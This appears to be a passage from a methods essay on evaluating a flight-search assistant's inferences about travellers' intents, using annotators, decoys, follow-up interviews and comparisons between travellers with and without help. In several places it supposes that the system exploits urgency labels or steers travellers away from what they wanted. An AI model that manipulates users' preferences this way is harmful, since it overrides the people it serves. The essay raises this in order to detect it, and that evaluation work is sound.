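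A system and human annotators can agree on the wrong intent. From the first half of a traveller's flight search, both might infer that the traveller wants "the cheapest flight", because the cheap flights in that half also left late. On the shortlist, the cheaper flights leave earlier, and the traveller pays more for a later one to get more sleep.

People who accept anything plausible give the system a high rating that no other evidence supports. Researchers can confirm this if travellers accept the decoys nearly as often as the system's inferences. If travellers reject most of the decoys, the system may have found a motive they hadn't mentioned, or persuaded them of one they didn't have.

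When a system mistakes a temptation for an intent, its inference can predict what a traveller books but not match what she says before or after. Suppose the system infers that she wants a flight marked "only two seats left". She keeps opening such flights, so the annotator agrees, and she books one. But she had written that she wanted a late departure, and a week later she denies that the number of seats mattered. An assistant that acted on this inference would show her more of these labels.

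An out-of-date statement produces almost the same pattern, except that the traveller accepts the inference a week later. She may have written "cheapest", found that the cheapest flight left at 5:00, and decided to pay $60 more so that she could sleep. In that case, the low score against her earlier statement does not reflect an error by the system.

Real results would mix these faults, and an average could hide them. A 50% match might mean the system is right about half of each person's trips, or always right about people with simple plans and always wrong about the rest. The researchers would need to look at which references disagree for each traveller and interview some of the travellers. Because the whole procedure is expensive, they could run it on a random sample and use the results to correct scores that cost less to collect from a larger group, as the airline did with its simulated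 customers.

Comparing travellers who got help with those who didn't shows whether the system changes what people want. Suppose 45% of the people without help book a flight that fits their earlier statement, compared with 25% of those with help. Many people then changed their minds while searching on their own, but more did so with the system's help. If the people it helped are also more likely to wish, a week later, that they had booked another flight, the system probably steered some of them away from what they wanted. If they are less likely to wish that, it may have shown them a better option.
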